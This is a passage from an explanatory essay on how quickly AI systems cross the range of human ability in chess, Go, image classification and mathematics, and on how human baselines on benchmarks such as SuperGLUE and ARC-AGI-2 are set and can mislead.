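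*How Smart Are Humans?* suggests that people might be only about 1.5 times as intelligent as other apes, and that language, which lets each generation build on the last, accounts for the rest of our lead. A species can acquire language only once, so AI might not be able to repeat the gain. One reply is that machines can share knowledge far better than people can, because a trained program can be copied almost instantly, while educating a physicist takes about twenty years.

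The chimpanzee argument shows that a small biological change can have enormous practical effects. But it is a single case, and nobody knows which differences between humans and chimpanzees mattered most. It is also about reaching human ability, rather than the gap between an average person and Einstein. Alexander was persuaded that the argument should not count for much.

### Measured differences between people

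AI Impacts tried to estimate the width of the human range by comparing how well people perform various tasks. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. Some people say that programmers differ by a similar factor, although others dispute this. These comparisons include only people who were good enough to enter the profession, so the range across all people should be wider. Physical ability varies less. AI Impacts reports that the fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, even though their bodies have nearly the same design.

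Other measurements give a narrower range. The psychologist David Wechsler, in *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), compared the best and worst of a thousand people on many physical and mental traits, and found that the best usually scored only two or three times as high as the worst. Research output depends on skill, training, effort and luck together, so it could vary tenfold even if each varied much less. AI Impacts acknowledges that its large ratios may reflect learning or non-cognitive skills. Schooling certainly matters, since most adults a thousand years ago could not read even though their brains were much like ours.

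Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, argues that the similarity of human brains does not mean engineers could easily cross the gap between them if the differences in human intelligence are as large as AI Impacts thinks. She says that this inference confuses a better design with a better copy of the same design. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, some of which can do hundreds of miles an hour while others barely crawl. Someone building a car from scratch might conclude that once it reaches two miles an hour, it will soon match the fastest of them. But a slow rocket car may only need an afternoon's repair to a broken fuel tank, because it already contains nearly all the design work that a fast one needs, while the person starting from scratch still has all of that work to do.

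The same is true of brains. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but this does not show that the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. In the extreme case, a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet, as Grace points out, AI passed the level of a dead person years ago and did not then quickly surpass living people.

Grace thinks that much of the variation in intelligence could come from harmful mutations. Each generation adds new ones, and natural selection removes some because people who carry more leave fewer descendants. Eventually the two rates balance. If every child received *U* new harmful mutations and each mutation reduced the expected number of offspring by a fraction *s*, people would carry about *U* / *s* of them on average. For example, if every child received one new mutation and each mutation reduced expected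 offspring by 1%, the average would be 100, and chance alone would leave most people with between 80 and 120. Some people would therefore be cleverer than others whether or not intelligence was difficult to design.

This is a strong objection to inferring fast progress from similar brains, and an equally strong one to inferring slow progress from large differences between people. If broken parts explain why some people score far below others, the size of the difference is no guide to how long engineers will take to cross it. Forecasters need to look instead at how long machines have taken.

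### Alexander's attempts to reconcile the two pictures

Alexander found Yudkowsky's diagram convincing until he saw AI Impacts' evidence that machines had crossed the human range slowly in one game after another. He had used Go as an example of a fast crossing. In 1997 the best program, Handtalk, beat an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start, and less than twenty years later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Alexander considers four ways the diagram and the evidence might both be right.

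The first is Grace's point about mutations, which Alexander accepts as an explanation of why people differ but not as an answer to his puzzle. A mouse still seems to him immeasurably further from an average person than that person is from Einstein.

His second idea is that people may use very little of their brains to play chess. He imagines a girl with a $5,000 gaming computer that her parents have locked so that it runs only Minecraft. If she needs a calculator, she has to build one out of blocks inside the game, and it will be extremely slow however good the computer is. Most people may play chess in this roundabout way, while masters use the parts of the brain that recognise faces and scenes. The worst players would then be close to the bottom of what is possible, and a machine could match them while still having far less general ability than a mouse. Driving is hard to explain this way.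 It relies on sight and movement, so it should suit the brain well, yet when Alexander was writing in 2017, self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

Third, a machine may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. Self-driving cars react faster than people and never get lost, but they had trouble with ice and with animals running into the road. A machine's average performance might fall inside the human range even though it did hardly any part of the task at a human level. Alexander thought it would be a strange coincidence for the average to land there so often. A commenter on Slate Star Codex had a good answer, which is that people hold contests only where both sides have a chance, and that rules out arithmetic. ENIAC passed the whole human range in arithmetic as soon as it was working, so a list of crossing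 times that included arithmetic would look less slow.

Finally, the human range could really be enormous. Alexander imagines a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A machine that started at zero and gained four points a year would match a chimpanzee after five years and the village idiot after 12.5. It would then need another 37.5 years to cross the human range and reach Einstein, even though every human on the scale scores well above a chimpanzee, as common sense requires.

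Alexander tried replacing his invented measurement with a real one, the encephalization quotient, which compares the size of an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger as a ratio (fivefold against threefold), but the gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger as a difference (5 points against 2). Nothing about the brains determines which comparison to use. Any diagram of this kind, including Yudkowsky's, has the same problem, because the distances between the points depend on the choice of scale.

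A very wide range would not guarantee slow progress either. Evolution went from chimpanzee-like apes to people in a few million years, so if that distance is vast, intelligence must be fairly easy to increase once the basic design exists. Alexander compares this to the hydrogen bomb, which physicists found very hard to invent but could then make bigger by adding more hydrogen.

### How long machines took

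*Crossing time* avoids some of these problems because it measures years instead of intelligence. It is the time the best machines took to go from the bottom of the human range on a task to above the top. AI Impacts estimated it for six tasks.

| Task | Bottom of the range | Top of the range | Crossing time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years | Nobody can trace the source of the early rating |
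| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 years | Early programs had no proper ratings |
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 years | The starting level is a guess |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 21 years (20 by these dates) | Two versions of the game, and no win over the very best players |
| Image classification | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years | Very few people set the human scores |
| Diabetic eye disease | 1996, just below expert level | 2016 | "Around ten years" (20 by these dates) | Leaves out everyone below expert level |

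The dates for the older games are rough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* relies partly on a rise in IBM's share price after a demonstration to infer that Samuel's program was at least as good as a beginner in 1956. It dates the end of the range by Chinook's draws with Tinsley, which do not show that Chinook was the better player.

In Go, the early figures are informed guesses by a programmer and a Go website. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) derives the final date from two results. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in May 2017, and a version announced in October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. If the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the newer one should win more than half. This assumes that a program that beats a strong player will also beat anyone that player beats. KataGo's losses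 to an otherwise weak attacker show that this can fail, though no one doubts that AlphaGo was stronger than Ke Jie by then.

Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, claims that in 1998 StarCraft programs could beat a new player, based on private conversations with people who write such programs. Those programs played the original game, whereas AlphaStar played its sequel. AlphaStar beat Grzegorz Komincz, who had finished about 13th in the main professional circuit in 2018. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, largely agrees with critics who thought AlphaStar won because it could control its units faster and more accurately than any person.

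Image classification is the one fast crossing on the list. Programs had to name the object in a photograph and could make five guesses. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), they took over 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and then three to pass a trained one. Yudkowsky's diagram predicts this pattern. But the untrained level (81%) was the median score of five people, and the trained level (about 95%) was one person's score. If people competed at this as seriously as they do at chess, the top of the human range would probably be higher.

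Eye disease screening is harder to place within the human range because a program can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes that it catches, and its specificity is the share of healthy eyes that it passes as healthy. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, gives specialists' averages as 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity. A 1996 program managed 88% and 84%, so it already caught more disease than the specialists but also raised more false alarms. Google's 2016 program scored 97.5% and 93.4% at one setting and was on a par with the eight specialists in its test. Not all later programs have done as well. Retinal Physician describes a comparison of seven algorithms on images from 23,724 American veterans, in which sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and most of the algorithms did no better than human graders.

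Correcting for these weaknesses would not shorten the crossing times for chess, Go and draughts from decades to a few years, but the weaknesses do make the list a poor basis for an average. Three of the six tasks are board games, and people chose to record these tasks because machines and humans were competitive at them for long enough to be interesting.

### The chess figures in detail

Chess has the best data, so it is worth working through. The 1957 program had a rating of about 800, Rybka was rated 2902 in 2006, and the best program of 2020 was rated 3558. The average gains were:

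(2902 − 800) / (2006 − 1957) = 2102 / 49 ≈ 43 points a year

(3558 − 2902) / (2020 − 2006) = 656 / 14 ≈ 47 points a year

Programs' ratings rose at about the same rate after passing the best human's rating as before. They did not show the speed-up on reaching the human range that a reader of Yudkowsky's diagram might have expected, and they did not stall at the top of that range.

The rating formula converts these gaps into results. In 2006 Rybka led Kasparov's best rating of 2851 by 51 points:

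1 / (1 + 10^(−51/400)) ≈ 0.57

So Rybka could have expected about 57% of the points in a long match with him, a lead that nobody would notice in a few games. The best program of 2020 led Rybka by 656 points:

1 / (1 + 10^(−656/400)) ≈ 0.98

At the start, the best programs were slightly better than the best human. After fourteen years of steady progress, a new program could have expected to score 98% of the points against them.

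The figure of 43 points a year is approximate. Many people rate the programs of the 1950s and 1960s between 800 and 1200, and starting from 1200 in 1957 would lower the rate to about 35 points a year. The separate rating pools for people and programs affect the first calculation most, because it starts with a rough guess on the human scale and ends with a rating from a list for programs. For the later period, AI Impacts counts about 11 years of progress beyond the best human in its summary but 14 in its text. Its dates imply 14. Using 11 would raise the later rate to about 60 points a year.

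The choice of starting point matters more than any of this. An average chess player is rated about 1500 and a professional about 2200. At 43 points a year, programs would need about 49 years to get from beginner to 2902, about 33 from the average player, and about 16 from the professional. Someone who wanted to show that machines cross the human range quickly could start from the professional and still use correct figures.

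### Mathematics since 2021

Mathematics is a better test of the two views than a board game, because it ranges from primary school to research level and people usually regard it as a sign of general ability. The systems that have improved most at it since 2021 are mainly language models, which also do many other things.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) introduced 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions and gave rough human scores. A computer science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics got about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. The best language model tested got 6.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated from models of different sizes and estimated that reaching 40% would take about 10^35 parameters, an impractical number.

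| Date | Test | System | Score | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | High-school competition problems (MATH) | Best language model tested | 6.9% | Student 40%, gold medallist 90% |
| June 2022 | The same | Google's Minerva | 50% | The same |
| September 2024 | The same | OpenAI's o1 | About 95% | The same |
| July 2024 | International Mathematical Olympiad | Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 of 42 points | Gold medal from 29 |
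| July 2025 | The same, with new problems | Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think; an experimental OpenAI model | 35 of 42 points each | Gold medal from 35 |
| November 2024 | FrontierMath, original set | Best of the leading models | Under 2% | Problems that take specialists hours or days |
| July 2025 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Best model | About 5% | Research-level problems |
| September 2026 | FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected set | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | The same level |

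Minerva, with 540 billion parameters (about 5 × 10^11), passed the student's score only 15 months after the calculation that implied no model ever would. It had trained on a large amount of mathematical text, wrote out its working, and chose the most common answer from many attempts. Professional forecasters were also surprised. Forecasts commissioned by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt in 2021 put the best score at about 13% in June 2022 and about 50% only in 2025.

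Models went from the student's score to the gold medallist's in a little over two years. That is much closer to what Yudkowsky's diagram suggests than to the decades machines took in chess, although two people are a small sample of the human range. Some of the later models may have seen the problems or close copies in training, which would make a score of 95% less impressive.

The Olympiad has new problems every year, so copying is less of a worry. The contestants are the best school-age mathematicians in the world, and nearly all adults would score close to zero. In 2024 people had to translate the problems into a formal language for DeepMind's programs, which spent up to three days on some of them. Human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. A year later both companies' systems read the problems in ordinary English and kept to the human time limit. Each solved five of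 the six problems, which gave it exactly the score needed for a gold medal, while several contestants solved all six.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI system would win gold by 2025, and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as at least 16%. Both expected that no system would. The result favours Yudkowsky, but only slightly. Someone who had thought the two men equally reliable should now think Yudkowsky's view about twice as likely as Christiano's.

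FrontierMath, which Epoch AI introduced in November 2024, starts at roughly the difficulty where the Olympiad stops. Mathematicians wrote the problems, which have definite answers that a computer can check. In 2025 Epoch AI gave eight teams of mathematically strong people four and a half hours to work on a sample of them. The average team solved about 19%, slightly less than a model available at the time, and together the teams solved about 35%. Tier 4, the hardest part, followed in July 2025. QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 and that Epoch AI considers the tier saturated, meaning too easy to separate the best systems.

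The two Tier 4 scores in the table are not strictly comparable. After finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch AI corrected the Tier 4 set and cut it to 43 problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, June 2026). Some models had presumably lost marks for right answers. But the corrections can explain at most a fraction of the rise from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months. The test also leaves out part of what research mathematicians do, such as deciding which questions are worth asking, so a nearly perfect score does not mean a model has reached the top of the human range in mathematics.

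### From decades to years

Machines now take years rather than decades to cross the human range on written mathematics tests. Models went from failing most high-school competition problems to solving nearly all of a research-level set in about five and a half years, and they crossed some stretches in between in one or two. This has not happened for every skill. Around 2015, AI Impacts placed robots in the "fumbling and slow" part of the human range for handling objects, and machines still lagged far behind at manual work in 2026.

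In mathematics, as in chess, the crossing time depends heavily on the starting point. Newell and Simon's program was proving theorems in logic in 1956, and in 1964 Daniel Bobrow's program STUDENT, written at MIT, could solve algebra problems from school textbooks if their wording was simple enough. Counting from either program, machines took at least sixty years to cross the human range in mathematics, longer than they took in chess. Counting from 2021 gives a short time partly because it leaves out the years when progress was slow. Starting there can be reasonable, since language models use almost nothing from STUDENT, but then the same reasoning applies to chess. AlphaZero started from random play in 2017 and overtook Stockfish after about four hours of training, so this one system crossed the human range in less than a day, compared with 49 years for the whole field.

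Developers have also put far more effort into recent systems. If the top of the human range takes *k* times as much effective computing power as the bottom, and the power available grows by a factor of *g* each year, the crossing time is:

*t* = log(*k*) / log(*g*)

Suppose *k* is a million. If computing power doubles every 18 months, as it did for much of the history of computer chess, *g* is about 1.6 and the crossing takes 30 years. Epoch AI's figures for recent AI imply growth by a factor of 10.7 a year when spending, chips and better algorithms are combined. At that rate, crossing the same range takes just under six years.

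So a short crossing does not prove that Yudkowsky was right about how close together people are. The formula can also be used to estimate *k* from the crossing time. At a growth factor of 10.7, the two and a quarter years between Minerva and o1 correspond to a *k* of about 200, which is small. But the student and the medallist were not at the ends of the human range. o1 also gained much of its lead by reasoning at length before answering, and Epoch AI's factor may not fully capture that.

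Steady growth can still feel sudden. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a machine's IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, the result is a minor paper. The year it goes from 66 to 200, it passes nearly everyone alive, though its rate of improvement hasn't changed. Christiano's smooth curve and Yudkowsky's abrupt arrival could both describe that year. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing reason to expect a large break in the trend itself, but that does not mean there will be decades to prepare. The time available depends on how fast the inputs grow, and it would lengthen if companies could no longer increase their spending as fast as they have in the past few years.

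## 2014 to 2026: how a human score is set on a test

Machines crossed the human range in image classification in three years, but the top of that range was one person's score. Chess has a world champion and rating lists covering many thousands of players. Most tests have neither, so the researchers who build them have to recruit people, give them the questions and turn their answers into a single number.

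The human baseline matters because researchers conventionally consider a problem solved once the best AI system, working alone, scores above it, as Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*.

### One student and 1,500 photographs

The yearly ImageNet image classification contest used 1,000 categories. In 2014 its organisers wanted a human score to compare with the programs' scores. Andrej Karpathy, a doctoral student at Stanford, did most of the work. He had thought of paying crowdworkers (people who do small tasks online for a fee) or asking colleagues, but the categories included more than a hundred breeds of dog, and few people were willing to learn them.

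Karpathy practised on several hundred photographs, then labelled 1,500 from the test set and got 5.1% of them wrong. A second person, who had practised less, labelled 258 and got 12% wrong. Most later sources, including AI Impacts, quoted Karpathy's figure as the human error rate.

In February 2015 researchers at Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94%, in a paper whose title claimed to surpass human-level performance. On 1,500 photographs, 5.1% is 76 mistakes and 4.94% is 74. When a person gets a share *p* of *n* questions wrong, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is about:

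1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The margin of error for Karpathy's score is 1.1 percentage points, so his error rate on the full test set of 100,000 photographs could easily have been between 4.0% and 6.2%. The Microsoft program's error rate was 0.16 points lower than his measured rate.

That margin accounts only for which photographs Karpathy happened to be given, and people's error rates differed by much more. A program of 2012 had beaten the median of AI Impacts' five untrained volunteers, who got between 11% and 26% wrong with no time limit. The best program of 2013 had beaten the second person's 12%. Programs therefore reached "human level" in 2012, 2013 or 2015, depending on which person they are compared with. By the end of 2015 the best program's error rate was 3.6%, which is clearly better than Karpathy's, though perhaps not better than that of somebody who had practised for years.

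### Crowdworkers as the human standard

Human scores on tests of reading and language came from more people, but mostly from crowdworkers with a few minutes of training. In SQuAD, a reading test from 2016, the reader sees a Wikipedia paragraph and a question, and marks the shortest stretch of text that answers it. At least three workers answered each question. The researchers took one worker's answer as the human answer and compared it with the others.

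Under the strictest scoring rule, a worker's answer had to match another worker's almost word for word. A worker who marked "in 1893" when the others had marked "1893" got no credit, though both answers are correct. A program trained on tens of thousands of these answers could learn which version workers usually chose. In January 2018, programs from Alibaba and Microsoft scored 82.4% and 82.7% under this rule, compared with 82.3% for the workers, and news outlets reported that computers could now read better than people.

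GLUE (2018) and its harder successor SuperGLUE (2019) are collections of language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Programs passed the human score on GLUE by mid-2019 and on SuperGLUE in January 2021. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) report in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (natural language understanding) that by 2023 the human score ranked 23rd on GLUE's leaderboard, eighth on SuperGLUE's and 30th on SQuAD 2.0's. The table shows where they say the human scores came from.

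| Test | People | Questions they answered | How their answers became one score | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | At least three workers per question | The full test | One worker marked against the others | $9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | About five workers per question | The full test | Majority vote | $10.50 |
| Sentence entailment (in GLUE and SuperGLUE) | Five workers per question | 500 of 3,000 | Majority vote | $17 |
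| Word meanings (SuperGLUE) | Annotators who were not dictionary experts | 300 of 1,400 | Average of individual scores | Unknown |
| Multi-sentence reading (SuperGLUE) | Four native speakers | All 166 | Majority vote | Unknown |
| Six other SuperGLUE tasks | Five workers per question | 100 per task | Majority vote | $23.75 |

The leading models of 2026 are far too good for any of these tests to distinguish between them. But researchers still set human scores in similar ways, and these older scores have been examined most thoroughly.

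### What two reviews found

Declerck and colleagues examined each task in SuperGLUE and SQuAD to find out who had supplied the human score, under what conditions, and whether the answer key contained mistakes. The best programs outscored people on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks.

They considered the most glaring problem to be that, on almost every SuperGLUE task, programs answered the full test while people answered only a sample. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, people answered 100 questions, about 3% of the test, and got 89% right. The five best programs scored between 90.5% and 92.4%. By the formula above, the margin of error on the human score is about six points either way, so we can't tell from these results whether the programs were better than the people. The leaderboard listed the scores without a margin of error.

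Pay and effort also varied a great deal. On another SuperGLUE task, workers earned $3.60 an hour. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay made some workers careless. This is plausible, but no task had two groups working for different pay, so nobody can say how many points higher the scores would have been with better pay. Time was also short on SQuAD 1.1, where the researchers advised workers to answer five questions in two minutes, or one every 24 seconds.

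Some of the answer keys were wrong. One BoolQ question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The official answer is yes, although the accompanying passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. In another task, "Mass of the object" is marked correct and "The object's mass" is marked wrong. A careful reader loses marks on such questions, but a program may still get them right by picking up accidental patterns that link the training questions to the test questions.

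Programs could also score well without the skill a test was meant to measure. In some entailment tests, programs did surprisingly well when they saw only the second sentence, because workers asked to write a false conclusion often just added a word like "not". One program's accuracy on a set of general-knowledge questions fell from 76% to below 2% when neither the question nor its answer had appeared in training.

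Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence that language models were superhuman, and that without fair tests nobody could claim that people were still better either. A forecaster in 2023 had another reason for caution, because the programs at the top of SuperGLUE were specialized and had been trained on each task's own examples. ChatGPT, which could do far more things, scored 58% on a task that required picking the more likely cause or effect. The specialized programs scored over 97% on it, and people scored 100%.

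In the 2025 paper *Human baselines in model evaluations need rigor and transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues drew up a checklist from the literature on measurement and applied it to 115 newer studies that had tested people for comparison with AI models. Romero and colleagues summarise the faults documented in that paper as small samples of whoever was easy to recruit, different questions for people and models, and no reporting of uncertainty.

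The time and tools allowed on a test need as much attention as the choice of people who take it. For GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, skilled people from other fields could use the web freely and spend as long as they liked. They took over half an hour per question on average and still scored only 34%. The GPQA paper reports these conditions, so a reader knows that the low score was not due to haste or a lack of references.

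### How the same faults can underrate AI

Most of the faults so far make people look worse than they are, but several of them also work the other way.

A majority vote is usually more accurate than the individual voters. If five workers each have an 80% chance of answering correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. The gain is smaller in practice because real workers often make the same mistakes. For the six SuperGLUE tasks in the last row of the table, the researchers also dismissed workers who had scored below the median in training, so the "human" score came from majority votes among the better half of the applicants. A program could score lower than that and still do better than almost any individual.

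Errors in an answer key can also make a program's score lower than it should be, as Epoch AI found with the FrontierMath problems. And if the human baseline comes from unusually able people, a system may surpass most of humanity without anyone noticing. For example, two people scored 97% and 98% on the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles from 2019. In a later study, crowdworkers averaged 64% on the public puzzles. In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% at its cheaper setting and 88% at a setting that cost about $20,000 a puzzle. Both scores were well below those of the two testers and well above the crowdworkers' average, even though the crowdworkers' puzzles were, if anything, easier than the hidden ones.

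### ARC-AGI-2: 60% or 100%

ARC-AGI-2, the successor to these puzzles, has much better human data and an even larger gap between two human standards. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report testing 407 members of the public in a conference room, at most 34 at a time, in 90-minute sessions. Participants were paid $115 to $150 for turning up and $5 for every puzzle they solved. Their results were not clearly related to their occupation or their experience with mathematics, programming or puzzles.

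ARC Prize (2025), which runs the test, published two human scores at the launch. The average person scored 60%. The "human panel" scored 100%, because each puzzle had been solved by at least two people.

Estimates of the average human score on ARC-AGI-2 range from 75% down to 53% or lower, depending on which puzzles are included and how the results are averaged. People solved 62% of everything they attempted, including puzzles that the researchers later dropped. For the remaining puzzles, Chollet and colleagues give 66% when they count every attempt equally and 75% when they group the results by puzzle. Both figures seem to include easy practice puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates the average for the 120 puzzles that ARC Prize uses to rank AI systems. About 4.8 of the nine or ten people who typically tried each puzzle solved it, an average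 of 53% or lower.

The 100% is a different kind of number. The researchers kept a puzzle in the ranking sets only if at least two people had solved it, so the panel's score had to be 100% however difficult the puzzles were. If each person has a chance *q* of solving a puzzle and nine people try it, the chance that at least two succeed is:

1 − (1 − *q*)⁹ − 9*q*(1 − *q*)⁸

A puzzle that 60% of people can solve has an over 99% chance of passing the filter, and one that only 20% can solve still has a 56% chance, so some very hard puzzles will have passed. The average participant attempted about 33 grids, so nobody in the study took the whole test, and there is no record of any individual scoring 100% on it.

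The 60% average presumably understates what the participants could have solved with more patience, though nobody knows by how much. They had a fixed time and earned money for each solution, so the best way to earn more was to skip puzzles that looked difficult. The researchers counted any puzzle that a person viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt, even if they then skipped it.

AI systems passed the human average first. In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%, about level with the LessWrong estimate. It cost $1.90 a puzzle, while ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $17. Early in 2026 Google's Gemini Deep Think reached 85%, above every version of the human average.

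No reported score has met the two-person standard. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in that year's contest scored 91.25% on a private set of puzzles, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. This leaves about ten puzzles in 120 unsolved. Some of them may be solvable only by luck, because some puzzles have more than one reasonable answer, which is partly why ARC Prize allows two attempts.

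The two-person standard is also unfair to AI if a single system has to meet it. Nine or ten people attempted each puzzle, and the standard was met if any two of them solved it. A comparable AI score would count a puzzle as solved if any two of nine or ten different systems solved it, and that score would be higher than the score of a typical one of those systems. In *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize explains that it changed the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3, the next test in the series, from the second-best player on each level to the median player.

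### A scale based on everybody

Careful sampling would cure many of these faults, but scores from different tests would still not be comparable. Beating doctors on one test and schoolchildren on another gives a forecaster two results and no common unit. Romero and colleagues propose using the same reference group for every test, namely the whole population of the world. They define the difficulty level of a question as:

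L = −log_B(p)

Here *p* is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly, and *B* is the base of the scale. With *B* = 10, a question that everyone can answer has level 0, one that 10% can answer has level 1, and one that 1% can answer has level 2. A question that 3% can answer has level −log₁₀(0.03), or about 1.5. (The paper sometimes uses a version with an additional √B, which raises every level by half, so the same question would have level 2.0. The distances between questions stay the same.)

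They started with questions that many people had already answered. The questions came from two international school tests, PISA and TIMSS; ICAR, an open reasoning test that nearly 97,000 people took in its original study; a two-minute test given to 168,415 British adults aged 40 to 69; and a set of 401 questions answered by 189 people in Britain and the United States. They left out every question that needed a picture.

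A language model then rated how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, on a scale from 0 to 5. Five language models estimated what percentage of all people alive would answer correctly. For example, one PISA question gives a formula that links a man's steps per minute to the length of his pace, and pupils must work out his walking speed. In the PISA sample, 19% of 15-year-olds got it right. Given this figure and a description of the pupils, the models had to estimate the percentage for the whole world, allowing for age, schooling, illness and how much adults forget.

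Finally, Romero and colleagues fitted a separate base for each ability, the factor by which success becomes rarer with each step up the 0-to-5 scale. The base was about 5 for knowledge and 1.6 for comprehension, so four steps up make success roughly 670 times rarer in knowledge but only 6.6 times rarer in comprehension. An AI system with the same rating in both would be matched by far fewer people in knowledge than in comprehension. They report that current AI is generally further up the human scale in knowledge than in other abilities.

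That fits what people notice about language models, but the bases are rough. Each comes from a line fitted to at most five points, and for reasoning about other people's minds the line sloped the wrong way, as if harder questions were easier. The paper attributes this to having too few hard examples.

### Can a language model guess how the world would do?

The whole scale depends on the models' estimates of *p*. Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity, so the estimates can't be checked directly. Romero and colleagues checked an easier step instead. They told the models how one subgroup had done, such as the younger people or those from one country, and asked how the full sample had done, which the researchers already knew.

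This worked well on ICAR, where the models were wrong by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. Assuming that the full sample had done as well as the subgroup would have given an error of about 7 percentage points.

It worked badly on TIMSS, where the models were wrong by 12 to 16 points and the same simple assumption was wrong by about 13. The assumption's results also correlated more strongly with the true ones, at 0.83 compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for the models. The comparison is approximate because the two sets of averages do not cover exactly the same groups, but the models seem to have added little or nothing on this test.

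The correlation was about 0.59 for a group of countries that included the United States, England, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, but about 0.02, no better than guessing, for a group that included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues present this as evidence that the method fails predictably as cultures get further from the models' training data. They may be right, but the five English-speaking countries hold only about one in twenty of the world's people, and the method would have to work for the rest to support a world scale.

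The models' estimates of results for the whole world also differed from one another. On ICAR, one model's estimates differed from the actual test-takers' results by 17 points on average, and another's by 34. Some difference is reasonable because the test-takers were mostly young and many were students, but at least one model's estimates must be wrong.

Errors of this kind matter most for hard questions, which are the ones that forecasts about advanced AI depend on. An error of 3.5 percentage points, as on ICAR, makes little difference if the true figure is 60%, because the estimated level still falls between 0.20 and 0.25. If the true figure is 3%, the same error could produce an estimate of 6.5%, which gives a level of 1.2, or an estimate of zero, for which no level can be calculated.

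Using everyone as the reference group also lowers the standard, because the world's population includes babies and people with dementia. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that AI may match this group more easily than a sample of healthy, educated adults. They argue that this does no harm if people use the group only to fix the units, much as the metre was first defined as a fraction of the distance from the pole to the equator. Researchers could then place doctors, schoolchildren and AI systems on the same scale. The idea seems good, but it needs real test results from many more countries before researchers can rely much on the levels.

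### What to ask about a claim

If a company reports that its model scored 88% on a medical exam and that doctors scored 85%, the value of the comparison depends first on which doctors took the exam, how the company found them and whether they had a reason to try hard. Ten doctors from one hospital are a weak basis for a claim about doctors in general. If individual scores typically vary by eight points around the mean, the average of ten doctors is uncertain by about five points either way, which is more than the model's three-point lead.

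The comparison also depends on whether the doctors and the model answered the same questions, and on how many they answered. At scores near 85%, a three-point margin of error requires about 540 questions. The 85% might also be the score of the average doctor, the best doctor or a majority vote, and these could easily differ by ten points.

Test conditions matter as much as the scores when comparing doctors with a model. The doctors may have worked from memory under a time limit, while the model may have searched the web or been scored on the best of many attempts. The doctors may also have lost marks to errors in the answer key, and the model may have seen the questions in training.

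Companies often leave out some details of how they set the human score. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' abilities in chemistry and biology, developers should state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had and how their test differed from the model's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from that spring with the standard and found noticeable differences. If a report gives none of these details, readers cannot tell whether a model's small lead over people is real.

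A forecaster should also check when the human score was set. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, warns against treating one historical score as "a fixed species-level constant". Doctors who can now consult an AI system may score higher than those who set the baseline. Kulveit and colleagues would test the doctor and the model together, and that result is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the model than knowing which of the two scored higher.

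## 2014 to 2026: surveys that ask when machines will match people

No benchmark covers everything people can do, so test scores alone cannot show when machines will match people overall. Several groups have asked experts for a date instead. In an early poll, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median date by which the 170 respondents saw an even chance of this was 2040. Respondents expected superintelligence to follow in less than 30 years.

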